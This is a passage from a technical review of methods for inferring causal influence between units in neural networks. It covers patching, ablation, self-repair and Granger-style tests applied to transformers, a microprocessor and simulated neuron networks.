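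In a transformer, path patching usually takes four passes, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes. The first two record the activations on the two prompts. The third changes A, holds the other units at their recorded values and saves what B computes. The fourth inserts that value of B into an otherwise normal run to measure its effect on the output. Using this kind of test, *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) found that one late attention head relied strongly on four earlier ones.

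A gradient estimates influence without replacing any activation. It is the rate at which B changes when A changes very slightly. In the example the gradient is 2, because A acts through both routes. At that rate, lowering A from 3 to 1 would lower B by 4, but B falls by only 3, because C reaches zero when A reaches 2 and cannot fall further. Attribution patching uses this approximation to save time. One backward pass gives the gradient of one target with respect to every earlier unit, whereas one ablation gives the effect of one source on every later unit, so gradients are useful for finding candidate causes of a single unit. However, Joshi and colleagues caution that sensitivity on one input may not hold for others.

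### What the tests cost

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 507,904 pairs in which one head is in a lower layer than the other. A researcher can test the total influence in all of these pairs on a given prompt with 992 ablation runs and one normal run. Each ablation shows one head's effect on every head in later layers, and the 32 heads in the last layer have no later heads to affect. If the researcher ablates the head at a single token position, the same run shows the effects at all later positions, and so at every lag.

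Path patching usually tests one arrow at a time, so testing for direct influence can take far more runs. Researchers often reduce the number by working backwards from the output, first finding the heads that directly affect it, then the heads that directly affect those, and so on. If the question is only how the later heads respond, a single pass can measure A's direct effect on all of them. The researcher changes A's output, keeps every other unit's contribution to the residual stream at its recorded value, and notes what each later head would have computed.

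People often justify observational screening by pointing out that it takes fewer runs than ablation. Recording activations on a thousand prompts takes a thousand runs, and in a model with about a thousand heads, ablating each head separately on every prompt would take about a million more. But the recordings only suggest where influence might be, whereas the ablations measure it.

Screening reduces the number of ablations by less than it reduces the number of pairs, because one ablation tests every arrow that leaves a head. A researcher can skip a head only if no arrow leaves it. Suppose a Granger analysis narrows the 507,904 pairs to 4,096 arrows, an average of about four per head. If the arrows were scattered at random among the permitted pairs, about 108 of the 992 heads below the last layer would have no outgoing arrows, most of them in the upper layers, and screening would remove about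 11 per cent of the ablations. Screening reduces the number of tests by the full factor of 124 only when each arrow needs its own test, as when a researcher measures how a single connection affects the model's output.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) describes another, faster alternative to analyzing recordings. The method attaches an adjustable gate to every head and uses gradients to fit all the gates at once, which takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. The gates show which heads help or hinder a task, but not which heads influence one another.

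More recordings cannot always replace an intervention. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove that no amount of recording can guarantee correct predictions about situations that never occur in the recordings. They trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures in which the colour of a digit matched its size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but disagreed with shape-based labels on 26 per cent of edits to a single digit.

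One method lists the explanations that fit the recordings, makes an edit for which they predict different results, and discards those that predicted wrongly. It needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture. A researcher who has inferred a Granger arrow from A to B can use the same logic, since changing A should change B if A influences B, but not if a common driver alone links them. The method's guarantee fails if the true explanation is not on the list. When a network bypassed a unit that every listed explanation relied on, some guarantees about that unit did not hold, and 20 random checks detected 69 per cent of these failures.

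Observation can still be the better choice when each run takes a great deal of compute, or when recordings exist but the researcher can no longer run the model. It also has an advantage when influence passes through long stretches of generated text. Lee and colleagues needed 1,500 answers for one 50-round recording, so repeating the task with each of 100 features changed would take 150,000 answers. Each altered run would also produce different text, and if the model picks tokens at random, the researcher would need many repetitions to separate the effect of the change from chance.

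### Scoring an inferred graph

A researcher who can intervene on even a small group of units can use the results to judge how far to trust the inferred graph elsewhere. The researcher infers one graph from recordings, builds a second from interventions on similar texts, and compares the two.

The score depends on how large an effect must be to count as an arrow and on whether the interventions measure total or direct influence. Almost every unit in a transformer has some tiny effect on almost every later one, so the researcher should set a minimum effect size in advance, such as a tenth of the target's normal variation. In a chain from X to Z to Y, a correct conditional Granger test finds the arrows from X to Z and from Z to Y, but measuring total effects adds a third, from X to Y. Scoring the test against total effects would count that third arrow as a miss, so a conditional test should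 be scored against a graph of direct effects.

Precision is the share of inferred arrows that the interventions confirm. Recall is the share of arrows found by intervention that the inferred graph also contains. Structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows a researcher would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the inferred graph into the interventional one, so lower is better.

The table shows an invented example with six units in six different layers. The architecture permits 15 arrows, and the interventions find six.

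| Graph (invented data) | Arrows | Correct | Precision | Recall | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granger test | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Strongest correlations | 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Random, on average | 7 | 2.8 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 7.4 |
| No arrows | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 6 |

The correlation graph links the seven most correlated pairs and takes each arrow's direction from the layer order. Compared with this much simpler method, the Granger test adds one correct arrow in this case.

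The random graph has the same number of arrows as the inferred one. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) also uses this control. It matters because some scores are better for sparse graphs. In the example, a graph with no arrows has a better distance than the correlation graph. The random arrows should also respect the architecture. If the researcher drew them from all 30 ordered pairs, only 1.4 would be correct on average, and the Granger test would look better because of directions that the researcher already knew.

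A graph with seven arrows chosen at random from the 15 permitted would include at least four correct ones 23 per cent of the time. The Granger result in the table could therefore easily be luck, despite its recall of 0.67. A convincing comparison needs more units or several separate groups of them.

### Activations the network would never produce

The interventional graph can also be wrong, because an intervention may put the network in a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the circle, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Grant, Han and colleagues also found unnatural activations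 in practice with three common intervention methods, including patching along an average difference between two classes.

Some of these activations are harmless, because later layers ignore the unnatural part. Others set off computations that the network never normally performs. In one of their examples, a small network recognizes class A when the sum of three hidden units is positive. The third unit computes

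$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and is zero for every natural input. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. For the class B input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, the result is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the other two output zero. The network switches its answer to A as the researcher expected, but it does so through a unit that plays no part in recognizing real examples of A.

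Grant and colleagues suggest reporting how far the changed activations are from natural ones, checking whether normally silent units have become active, and repeating the intervention in different contexts. Another control is a random change of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses this control in an image model, keeping the size and position of each ablation but removing its relation to what the ablated part had computed. If B responds just as strongly to random changes in A, the ablation may show only that B is sensitive to disturbance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) warns that damage from unnatural activations can make units look more important than they are.

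### When other parts compensate

An ablation can also make a unit look less important than it is, because later layers can compensate for it. McGrath and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time and found that a later attention layer often then contributed more to the predicted token, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers normally lower that token's score, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the token's score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but incomplete compensation, known as self-repair, after ablations of individual heads.

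Under self-repair, the arrow from the ablated unit to the compensating one still represents directed influence, because setting the first unit to a different value changes the second. The error comes in judging the ablated unit's effect on the output, which seems small because the two changes partly cancel downstream.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a standard task in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people received something. The model normally scores the correct name 2.57 points above the other. Removing the three heads that mainly write the correct name lowers this margin by only 0.28, because backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each head alone.

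One way to find backup heads is to measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows when the main heads are gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.941 at ranking the known backups above other heads, compared with 0.665 for the best gradient-based measure on the intact model. It needs only two runs per candidate on each prompt, so it is practical for a whole model, but the researcher has to know the main heads first.

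Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on. They argue that the compensating units were already counteracting the ablated unit, and that removing it only releases them. They tested four language models on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite statement, and measured how much other units contributed at each step.

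Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the size of the intervention, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the main neurons. A unit that switches on in an emergency should instead stay flat and then jump. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between with a typical error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. This is good evidence of a connection that is always active. However, the 81 directions were chosen for their links to words about truth, and the lines failed for changes beyond the opposite statement's value.

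Zero, mean and resample ablation change a unit's activation by different amounts, so they can give different effects for the same arrow from A to B. Setting A to several values shows whether B responds steadily or only to extreme changes.

The direction of patching also matters. Suppose B equals the larger of A and D, and that A and D are both 1 on one prompt and both 0 on another. Copying A's 0 into the first run leaves B at 1, because D is still 1, but copying A's 1 into the second run raises B from 0 to 1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences like this in GPT-2 small. Restoring one of the main name heads in a run on an altered prompt raised the margin by 2.575, but replacing the same head's output in a normal run lowered it by only 0.294.

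For prompts that differed in a single word, the two patching directions gave almost identical rankings of heads, with a correlation of 0.996. For less similar prompts in larger models, the correlation was as low as 0.10. Patching between very similar prompts therefore gives more consistent results, but it may miss heads that respond only to larger differences. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also found that three of the four backup heads most similar to the main ones had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present, which complicates the account of backups.

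A small effect from one ablation is weak evidence that a unit has no influence on the output. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found that, in one vision-language model, 85.5 per cent of the answers changed by ablating a group of 21 heads could not be changed by ablating any single head. In another model, the figure was 35.3 per cent. Testing only direct paths can also miss influence. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that backup heads contributed more when the main heads were removed completely, but not when only the direct input from those heads was cut. The influence on the backups must have travelled largely through other units, so a graph of direct effects would leave it out.

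### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability research often words its conclusions more strongly than its experiments allow. They rank causal questions on three levels. The lowest is association, the next is the average effect of a change, and the highest is what would have happened in a particular case. A Granger test on recordings belongs to the lowest level, so it supports the claim that A predicts B but not that A drives B. An ablation supports the claim that changing A changes B on average, under the conditions tested. It does not show that B needs A, or that no other unit could have the same effect.

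In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models to compare the wording of claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of 185 claims, 53.5 per cent were worded more strongly than the method allowed. Typical cases were patching experiments reported as finding "the circuit" for a behaviour, which implies that there is only one. A more lenient reading of conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47 per cent, and the models agreed only moderately in their ratings. Joshi and colleagues say that the result concerns wording and is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

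Counterfactual claims, the highest level of the causal hierarchy, are easier to establish for units than for concepts. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with only unit A changed and see exactly what unit B would have been. It is much harder to establish what would have happened if the model had "believed" something else, because that requires knowing which activations make up the belief.

A claim about an average effect needs enough runs to support it. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the results and stops when they look convincing will report too many effects. Asiaee replaces this interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each check, with a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true average.

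The more efficient version works like a series of bets against each possible average $m$. Starting with a capital of 1, the capital after $n$ runs is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big),$$

where $Y_t$ is the score from run $t$, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_t$ is a bet based only on earlier runs. If $m$ is the true average, the capital has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The method therefore rules out any $m$ for which it does. Asiaee used it to test whether restoring 13 heads in GPT-2 small recovers at least 90 per cent of the model's normal preference for the correct name, on average. It confirmed this after 102 runs, while a simpler confidence sequence needed 1,875. Neither can tell whether the score measures the right thing or whether the intervention produced unnatural activations.

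Testing many arrows requires a further correction, which Asiaee makes by dividing the permitted error rate among the tests. If the number of runs is fixed in advance, covering all 507,904 possible arrows between heads at once raises the requirement from the earlier figure of 738 runs for a single effect to 3,366 runs per ablated head. The increase is less than fivefold because the number of runs required grows only with the logarithm of the number of arrows.

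## How the methods fare on systems whose wiring is known

Researchers can also test a method on a system whose connections they know. A computer chip is a demanding example. Its designers specified every wire, it performs real computations, and a simulation can reproduce its activity exactly.

### Arrows between the parts of a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Using a simulator that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors, they recorded the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. One of their methods was conditional Granger causality, which they took from Ding and colleagues.

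They used regions of the chip as units, not single transistors. Two regions were parts of the decoder, which turns each instruction into control signals. The others contained the status bits, the registers (small stores for working values) and the accumulator (a special register for the results of arithmetic). For each region, they added up the switching of nearby transistors, giving less weight to more distant ones, and smoothed the total over four time steps. This imitates the local field potential, an electrical signal that reflects the combined activity of many neurons. Each game supplied 100 trials of one millisecond each. They used 20 lags because BIC levelled off at that number.

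The test correctly indicated that the decoder influences the status bits and the registers, and that the registers influence the accumulator. But for Donkey Kong it also indicated influence between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. For Pitfall it indicated no influence from the accumulator to the registers, although the accumulator does affect them. Jonas and Kording concluded that the method might offer some high-level insight but revealed little about how the processor works. They argued that even a reliable map of influence between regions would leave a researcher far from understanding the computations inside them.

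The missing arrow may be less of a mistake than it seems. The 6502 copies the accumulator's value into another register only when the program instructs it to. If Pitfall seldom did this while starting up, the accumulator had little influence on the registers in those recordings, even though the wires were there. Changing the accumulator's value during the run would have shown whether it affected the registers. Jonas and Kording instead forced each transistor on, one at a time, and checked whether the game still started. For 1,560 transistors, this stopped all three games, and for 186 it stopped only one. They warn against calling any of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each performs a small general operation, such as part of an addition.

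The Granger result shows that the test can fail on a deterministic machine, but not how often. Five regions allow only 20 arrows, and the study gives no error rate or comparison with a random graph. It also doesn't separate the possible causes of error, such as averaging, which mixes signals from neighbouring circuits, and the chip's clock, which is a common driver of every part.

### Simulated neurons with weak connections

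The wiring of a simulated network of neurons is known, so a researcher can check a method's result for every possible connection. Tian and colleagues simulated 100 excitatory neurons, which communicate through brief pulses called spikes. A spike in an excitatory neuron makes its targets more likely to fire. Each neuron connected to each other neuron with probability 0.25 and had its own random input. They tested one pair at a time, using a single past value of each neuron and a delay of 3 milliseconds.

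Granger causality, transfer entropy, delayed correlation and delayed mutual information each gave every real connection a higher score than every absent one, even when only 20 of the 100 neurons were recorded.

This success is surprising because a pairwise test can easily mistake an indirect influence for a direct one. Tian and colleagues attribute the success to weak connections. One spike changed a target neuron's probability of firing by less than 0.01. The effect through an intermediate neuron is roughly the product of two such changes, or less than 0.0001, so a threshold can separate direct from indirect influence.

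There are many indirect routes, however, and their effects add up. In a linear approximation with $N$ neurons, connection probability $p$ and weight $w$, the combined effect of all the indirect routes between two neurons is about

$$\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{r^2}{1 - r}, \qquad r = Npw,$$

provided that $r$ is below 1. With $N = 100$, $p = 0.25$ and $w = 0.01$, the indirect routes add up to about 0.0008, a twelfth of the direct effect. If the weights are three times as strong, the indirect routes add up to 0.0225, not far below the direct effect of 0.03. *Strong and localized recurrence* makes the same point about real circuits: *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* describes how longer and longer paths affect the correlation between two neurons as recurrent connections strengthen.

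Tian and colleagues also got worse results when neurons tended to fire together. The table gives the ranking score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The last column covers only periods when the neurons were not synchronized.

| Simulated network | All data | Unsynchronized periods |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 1 | – |
| Synchronized activity | above 0.88 | above 0.99 |
| Moderately correlated inputs | above 0.88 | above 0.99 |
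| Excitatory and inhibitory neurons | above 0.71 | above 0.99 |

Spikes made the task easier because a spike train depends little on its own past. When Tian and colleagues used the neurons' continuous voltages instead, the four measures no longer agreed, and delayed correlation and mutual information could give the wrong connections. Most activations in an artificial network are continuous, like the voltages.

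The same study reports scores above 0.97 for 131 neurons in a mouse brain, but this is much weaker evidence because nobody knew the true connections. The researchers instead fitted two overlapping curves to the transfer entropy values, one for connected pairs and one for unconnected pairs, and treated the fitted curves as the truth.

### When correlations determine the connections

Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, derived conditions under which correlations reveal connections in a large class of nonlinear networks. Let $V_{ij}$ be the effective connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, which combines the weight with how strongly $i$ responds to input. The matrix

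$$G = (I - V)^{-1} = I + V + V^2 + V^3 + \cdots$$

then adds up the influence along all paths, with $V^2$ covering paths of two connections, $V^3$ paths of three, and so on. They proved that, in a large network,

$$C = G \Lambda G^\dagger \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = G \Sigma.$$

Here $C$ contains the correlations between neurons at a given frequency, and $R$ describes how each neuron would respond to a small extra input to any other. $\Lambda$ is the effective noise in each neuron, $\Sigma$ is each neuron's own responsiveness, and $\dagger$ denotes the conjugate transpose. Because $G$ appears in both equations, the correlations contain information about what an intervention would do.

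The remaining problem is to separate direct connections from longer paths. Wakhloo and Mizera do this by looking at fast fluctuations, which each connection weakens. In a standard neuron model, the effect of one connection falls with frequency to the power 1.5. Doubling the frequency therefore makes a direct effect 2.8 times smaller, but an effect through two connections 8 times smaller. At high frequencies, only the direct connections matter:

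$$C_{ij} \approx V_{ij} C_{jj} + C_{ii} V_{ji}^*.$$

The first term is the influence of $j$ on $i$, and the second is the influence of $i$ on $j$. A spike takes time to affect its target, so the two terms have different timing and can be estimated separately. An unrecorded neuron that drives both $i$ and $j$ adds little error to the estimates, because its effect on their correlation also passes through two connections and fades quickly.

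The method was tested on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, each receiving input from about 100 others, with 200 of the neurons recorded for 5.6 hours of simulated time. The correlation between true and estimated connection strengths was 0.86 for excitatory neurons and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. The inhibitory connections were four times as strong on average, which probably made them easier to estimate.

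The proof requires that the network be stationary, that its activity be asynchronous (the neurons do not fluctuate together in a few strong shared patterns), and that the random part of each neuron's outside input be independent of the others'.

### Strong connections and the wrong model

The methods are much less reliable when connections are strong. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that even sophisticated methods tend to infer connections between highly correlated but unconnected neurons. This happens even with unlimited data from every neuron, so neither a short recording nor a hidden common driver can explain these errors.

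Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes the simulations, in which neurons formed a ring and the weight between any two depended only on how far apart they were. The researchers scaled all the weights together, from weak ones typical of sensory circuits to strong ones typical of memory circuits. When the weights were strong, a wide range of inference methods produced the same kind of false connections.

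The cause is a mismatch between how the network really works and the model that the method assumes. Suppose a recorded neuron $Z$ drives two others with strength $g$, reaching one a step later than the other:

$$A_t = g\max(0, Z_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad B_t = g\max(0, Z_{t-2}) + \eta_t.$$

$Z$ and both noise terms are independent standard normal draws. $A$ has no influence on $B$, so a Granger test that includes two lags of $Z$ should detect no influence. But a linear regression on $Z$ explains only about 73 per cent of the variance of $\max(0, Z)$. $A$ and $B$ still share the rest, so $A$'s past improves the prediction of $B$.

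| Strength $g$ | Correlation of $A_{t-1}$ with $B_t$ | False log ratio from $A$ to $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.658 |

The error is small enough to ignore when connections are weak, but when they are strong, the false arrow's log ratio is more than four times the 0.148 for the real influence in the first worked example. A longer recording only makes the estimate of the wrong value more precise. Replacing $Z$ with $\max(0, Z)$ in the regressions would bring the log ratio to zero.

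Das and Fiete regard some mismatch as inevitable in models of the real world. Mismatch is easier to reduce for an artificial network, because its equations are available. In a small recurrent network, the regression can use the network's own activation function. The right function is much harder to write down for two attention heads with several layers between them, and a linear model of their norms is certainly wrong.

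Das and Fiete also suggest reducing the bias by pushing the circuit far from its usual activity with a simple suppressive input. Medical Xpress quotes them as saying that, with enough data of this kind, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods do on ordinary recordings. The suppressive input is an intervention, like the brief pulse that Ogino and colleagues used to revive a faded oscillation, but it doesn't require changing one neuron at a time.

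### Half of the arrows right

Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, examined how the accuracy of inferred connections depends on a network's activity. They simulated 512 neurons in 64 small clusters and varied the average axon length, the strength of the excitatory connections and the amount of noise. Longer axons produced more connections between clusters. For each setting, they recorded 200 seconds of spikes and inferred connections with generalized transfer entropy, a version designed for neural recordings.

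The table gives the best recall and the best precision at the strictest threshold. The two figures in a row may come from different settings.

| Average axon length | Best recall | Best precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 mm | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 mm | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 3.0 mm | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Even under the best conditions, only about half of the inferred connections were real, and the method overestimated the share of two-way connections in every setting. But it did much better than chance. Connections picked at random would have been real about 1 per cent of the time in the networks with the shortest axons and about 4 per cent of the time in those with the longest, because only that share of the possible connections existed.

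These low proportions explain part of the contrast with the perfect score of Tian and colleagues. Suppose a method finds every real connection and wrongly reports 1 per cent of the absent ones. In a network of 100 neurons where a quarter of the possible connections exist, it would report 2,475 real connections and 74 false ones, for a precision of 0.97. In a network of 512 neurons where 1 per cent exist, it would report about 2,600 of each, for a precision of 0.50. A ranking score would look excellent in both cases. Influence between units in a language model may be sparse too, so a high ranking score would not mean that most reported connections are real.

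Accuracy also depended on the balance between excitation and noise. With strong excitation and little noise, the neurons fired in synchronized bursts, and the inferred graph contained too many tightly connected groups. When noise dominated, the inferred graph looked random. The best results came from settings in between, usually those where the amount of joint activity varied most. The link between this variation and accuracy was weak in the most clustered networks, so varied activity does not always mean that the inferred connections are accurate.

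The generalized method comes from *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals*, which tried to recover only excitatory connections. This avoided some known causes of failure. For example, when an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron fire together onto the same target, their effects can cancel. Influences of opposite sign are also common in artificial networks, but researchers cannot exclude them so easily there.

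The choice of measure can also matter. Lansdell, Milovanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Reconfiguring motor circuits for a joint manual and BCI task*, compared four measures on three minutes of activity from 30 simulated neurons that all received the same 2 Hz pulsing input. Transfer entropy ranked the true connections best, ahead of a linear Granger test, a Granger test designed for spike counts, and covariance. In the network of Tian and colleagues, where the inputs were independent, the equivalent measures performed equally well. One small simulation is not enough to show that transfer entropy is generally better when neurons share input.

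### Networks trained to do a task

Researchers designed the connections in all of these simulated networks or drew them at random. Training gives a network more organized activity, which can make its weights harder to recover. *CORNN* (Dinc, Shai and colleagues, 2023) provides a comparison. Its method resembles the full regression in a Granger test, though it is not itself a Granger test. It finds the weights that best predict every unit's next activation from the current activations of all units, using the correct nonlinear function.

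For random recurrent networks with chaotic activity, the estimated weights were close to perfect, in tests that included one with 5,000 units and 30,000 time steps. Dinc and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on the 3-bit flip-flop, a memory task in which it has to remember the latest pulse on each of three inputs. Their fitted copy reproduced the network's outputs and the activity of its units, but its weights did not fully match the originals, even though both networks followed the same equations. Dinc and colleagues suggest that recovering the weights would take more trials and perhaps interventions.

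A copy can reproduce the activity and still have the wrong weights. Suppose units 1 and 2 always have the same activation during the task, and together they determine unit 3. Weights of 0.4 and 0 from units 1 and 2 to unit 3 then produce the same recording as weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Raising unit 1 alone by 1 would distinguish them, because unit 3's summed input would rise by 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Many units in a flip-flop network vary together because the network spends most of its time near eight states, one for each combination of remembered pulses.

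*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* found that standard models of influence between neurons typically have systematic errors, partly because different parameters can fit the same data. Deciding which parameters to include before estimating their values reduced these errors.

In a harder test, Dinc and colleagues trained a network of 5,000 units to produce a timed response, recorded only 500 of them, and fitted a model whose equations differed somewhat from the network's. The model estimated the connection weights poorly, but it correctly predicted how the recorded units would react to a small distracting input that was absent from the fitting data. The trained network tended to return to its usual path after a disturbance, which may have made the prediction easier. A model can therefore predict how a whole network responds to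 a change without correctly identifying which unit influences which.

### What the successful cases had in common

The most useful feature of the successful simulations is that each neuron receives its own independent noise. When this noise makes one neuron fire, any later change in another neuron must be due to that firing, because nothing else in the network received the same input. The noise therefore works like a long series of small random interventions that the experimenter did not have to perform.

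It also determines how long a recording needs to be. In a linear regression, the standard error of an estimated weight from $X$ to $Y$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n v}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $Y$ that the full regression leaves unexplained, $n$ is the number of steps, and $v$ is the part of $X$'s variance that the other predictors cannot account for. To estimate a weight of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02 when $\sigma^2 = 1$, a researcher needs 2,500 steps if $v = 1$ and 250,000 if $v = 0.01$. If $v = 0$, no recording is long enough. And if the remaining variation in $X$ comes from something unrecorded that also affects $Y$, the estimate stays wrong however long the recording is.

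Chaotic activity can partly replace outside noise, because it keeps the units from varying together. This helps explain why Dinc and colleagues could recover the weights of random networks with very little added noise. The activity of their trained network was less varied.

The table compares the conditions in the successful spiking simulations with those in trained networks.

| Condition | Spiking networks recovered well | Trained recurrent network | Transformer reading a fixed text |
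|---|---|---|---|
| Private noise | Separate random input to each neuron | Usually none | None |
| Strength of influence | Weak for each connection | Often strong enough to hold a memory | Varies with the text |
| Joint activity | Largely asynchronous | Shared patterns that follow the task | Shared responses to the same tokens |
| Timing of direct and indirect influence | Direct influence is faster | One step per connection | Both can occur at the same token |
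| Available data | Minutes to hours | Almost unlimited | Almost unlimited |

Direct influence is easier to distinguish from indirect influence in a recurrent network than in the spiking networks. Direct influence takes exactly one step and a path through another unit takes two, so a researcher who records every step does not need the high-frequency method of Wakhloo and Mizera. Timing is much less informative in a transformer, because direct and indirect influence can both arrive at the same token.

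Both kinds of trained network can supply as much data as a researcher is willing to compute. Wakhloo and Mizera used 5.6 hours of data at half-millisecond resolution, which is about 40 million time steps, and a small language model can process that many tokens with fairly little compute. But more text doesn't provide private noise or correct the kind of bias that Das and Fiete found even with unlimited data.

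A researcher could supply the missing noise by adding a small, independent random number to each unit's activation as the network runs. If A influences B, B's activation would then vary with the number added to A. No common driver could produce this relationship, because the added number does not depend on the text or on any other unit. Subtracting B's activation in an unaltered run on the same text would remove most of the unrelated variation, so less data would be needed. This method is a form of intervention. It measures total influence, and only for small changes, but each run tests every unit at once.

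Testing a method on a transformer also requires knowing which heads or features influence which others, and a list of weights does not provide this. A researcher can build a model with a known answer by setting the weights by hand. For example, one head could copy information about the previous token into the residual stream, and a head in the next layer could use it to find an earlier occurrence of the current token. A good method should report an arrow from the first head to the second, and no arrow to the second head from other heads in the first layer whose output it does not read.

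## Published attempts on attention heads and layers

Few researchers have tried to infer influence between attention heads or layers from recorded activations. The studies with detailed results use an undirected measure, and the proposals for inferring the direction of influence include no results.

### Synergy between pairs of heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave language models 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: correcting grammar, labelling parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, imaginative writing and emotional situations. Each model wrote 100 tokens for each prompt, and the researchers recorded the norm of every head's output at every token. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they recorded the experts instead, which are small networks that each process only some of the tokens.

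They then applied the decomposition by Mediano and colleagues to every pair of heads and used two of its 16 parts. Persistent synergy is information that the two norms provide only together, both at the current step and at the next. Persistent redundancy is information that either norm provides on its own at both steps. They averaged each quantity over all the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads from lowest to highest on each, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 1,000 heads, a head ranked 900th for synergy and 200th for redundancy would score 700.

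The scores were highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late layers, in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families. The researchers call the middle region a synergistic core, after a similar pattern in the human brain. To find out whether training produces the pattern, they analysed copies of Pythia-1B saved at different points in training. The pattern was absent from the earliest copies and emerged gradually.

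They also drew networks of heads, using the pair scores as link strengths. The synergy network had shorter routes between heads, while the redundancy network split into more distinct clusters, as in the brain. The links have no direction because the score for heads A and B is the same in either order. The decomposition includes directed parts, but the study did not use them.

### A high score for unrelated heads

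Two heads with no connection at all can receive a high synergy score. Suppose the norms of A and B each keep 0.8 of their previous value, with independent normal noise. Each norm then provides

$$i = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.8^2) = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

about its own next value and nothing about the other's. The method starts from a table of how much information each source provides about each target. Where several sources or targets share information, it uses the smallest of the individual amounts. Riedl and Rosas report that the synergistic-core study used this rule.

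| Source now | Shared by both next norms | A's next norm | B's next norm | Both next norms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | $i$ |
| A | 0 | $i$ | 0 | $i$ |
| B | 0 | 0 | $i$ | $i$ |
| A and B together | $i$ | $i$ | $i$ | $2i$ |

Persistent synergy is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the signs of its row and column. The "shared" and "together" rows and columns have a plus sign, and the single-head rows and columns have a minus sign. The four rows contribute $i$, 0, 0 and $i$, for a total of $2i$, or 1.02 nats.

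The error starts in the top right corner, where A and B each provide 0.51 nats about the pair's future. The rule therefore counts this amount as shared even though the heads are unrelated, as it did with the two independent bits in the earlier example.

With a memory of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the unrelated heads would score only 0.17 nats. Two heads with identical norms and a memory of 0.8 would score zero for synergy and 0.51 nats for redundancy. The ranking may therefore largely separate heads whose norms vary slowly and independently from heads whose norms rise and fall together. A simple control would be to subtract the same score computed on traces from mismatched prompts. The synergistic-core study does not report this control.

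The pattern's gradual appearance during training shows that the model learned something, but not necessarily influence between heads. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a learned relationship between heads' keys that cannot be influence. Keys are the vectors that a head compares with the current token to decide which positions to attend to. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear formula based on the keys of five other heads explained an average of 76 per cent of the variance of a head's keys. A single other head explained less than 5 per cent on average before training and a median of 57 per cent afterwards.

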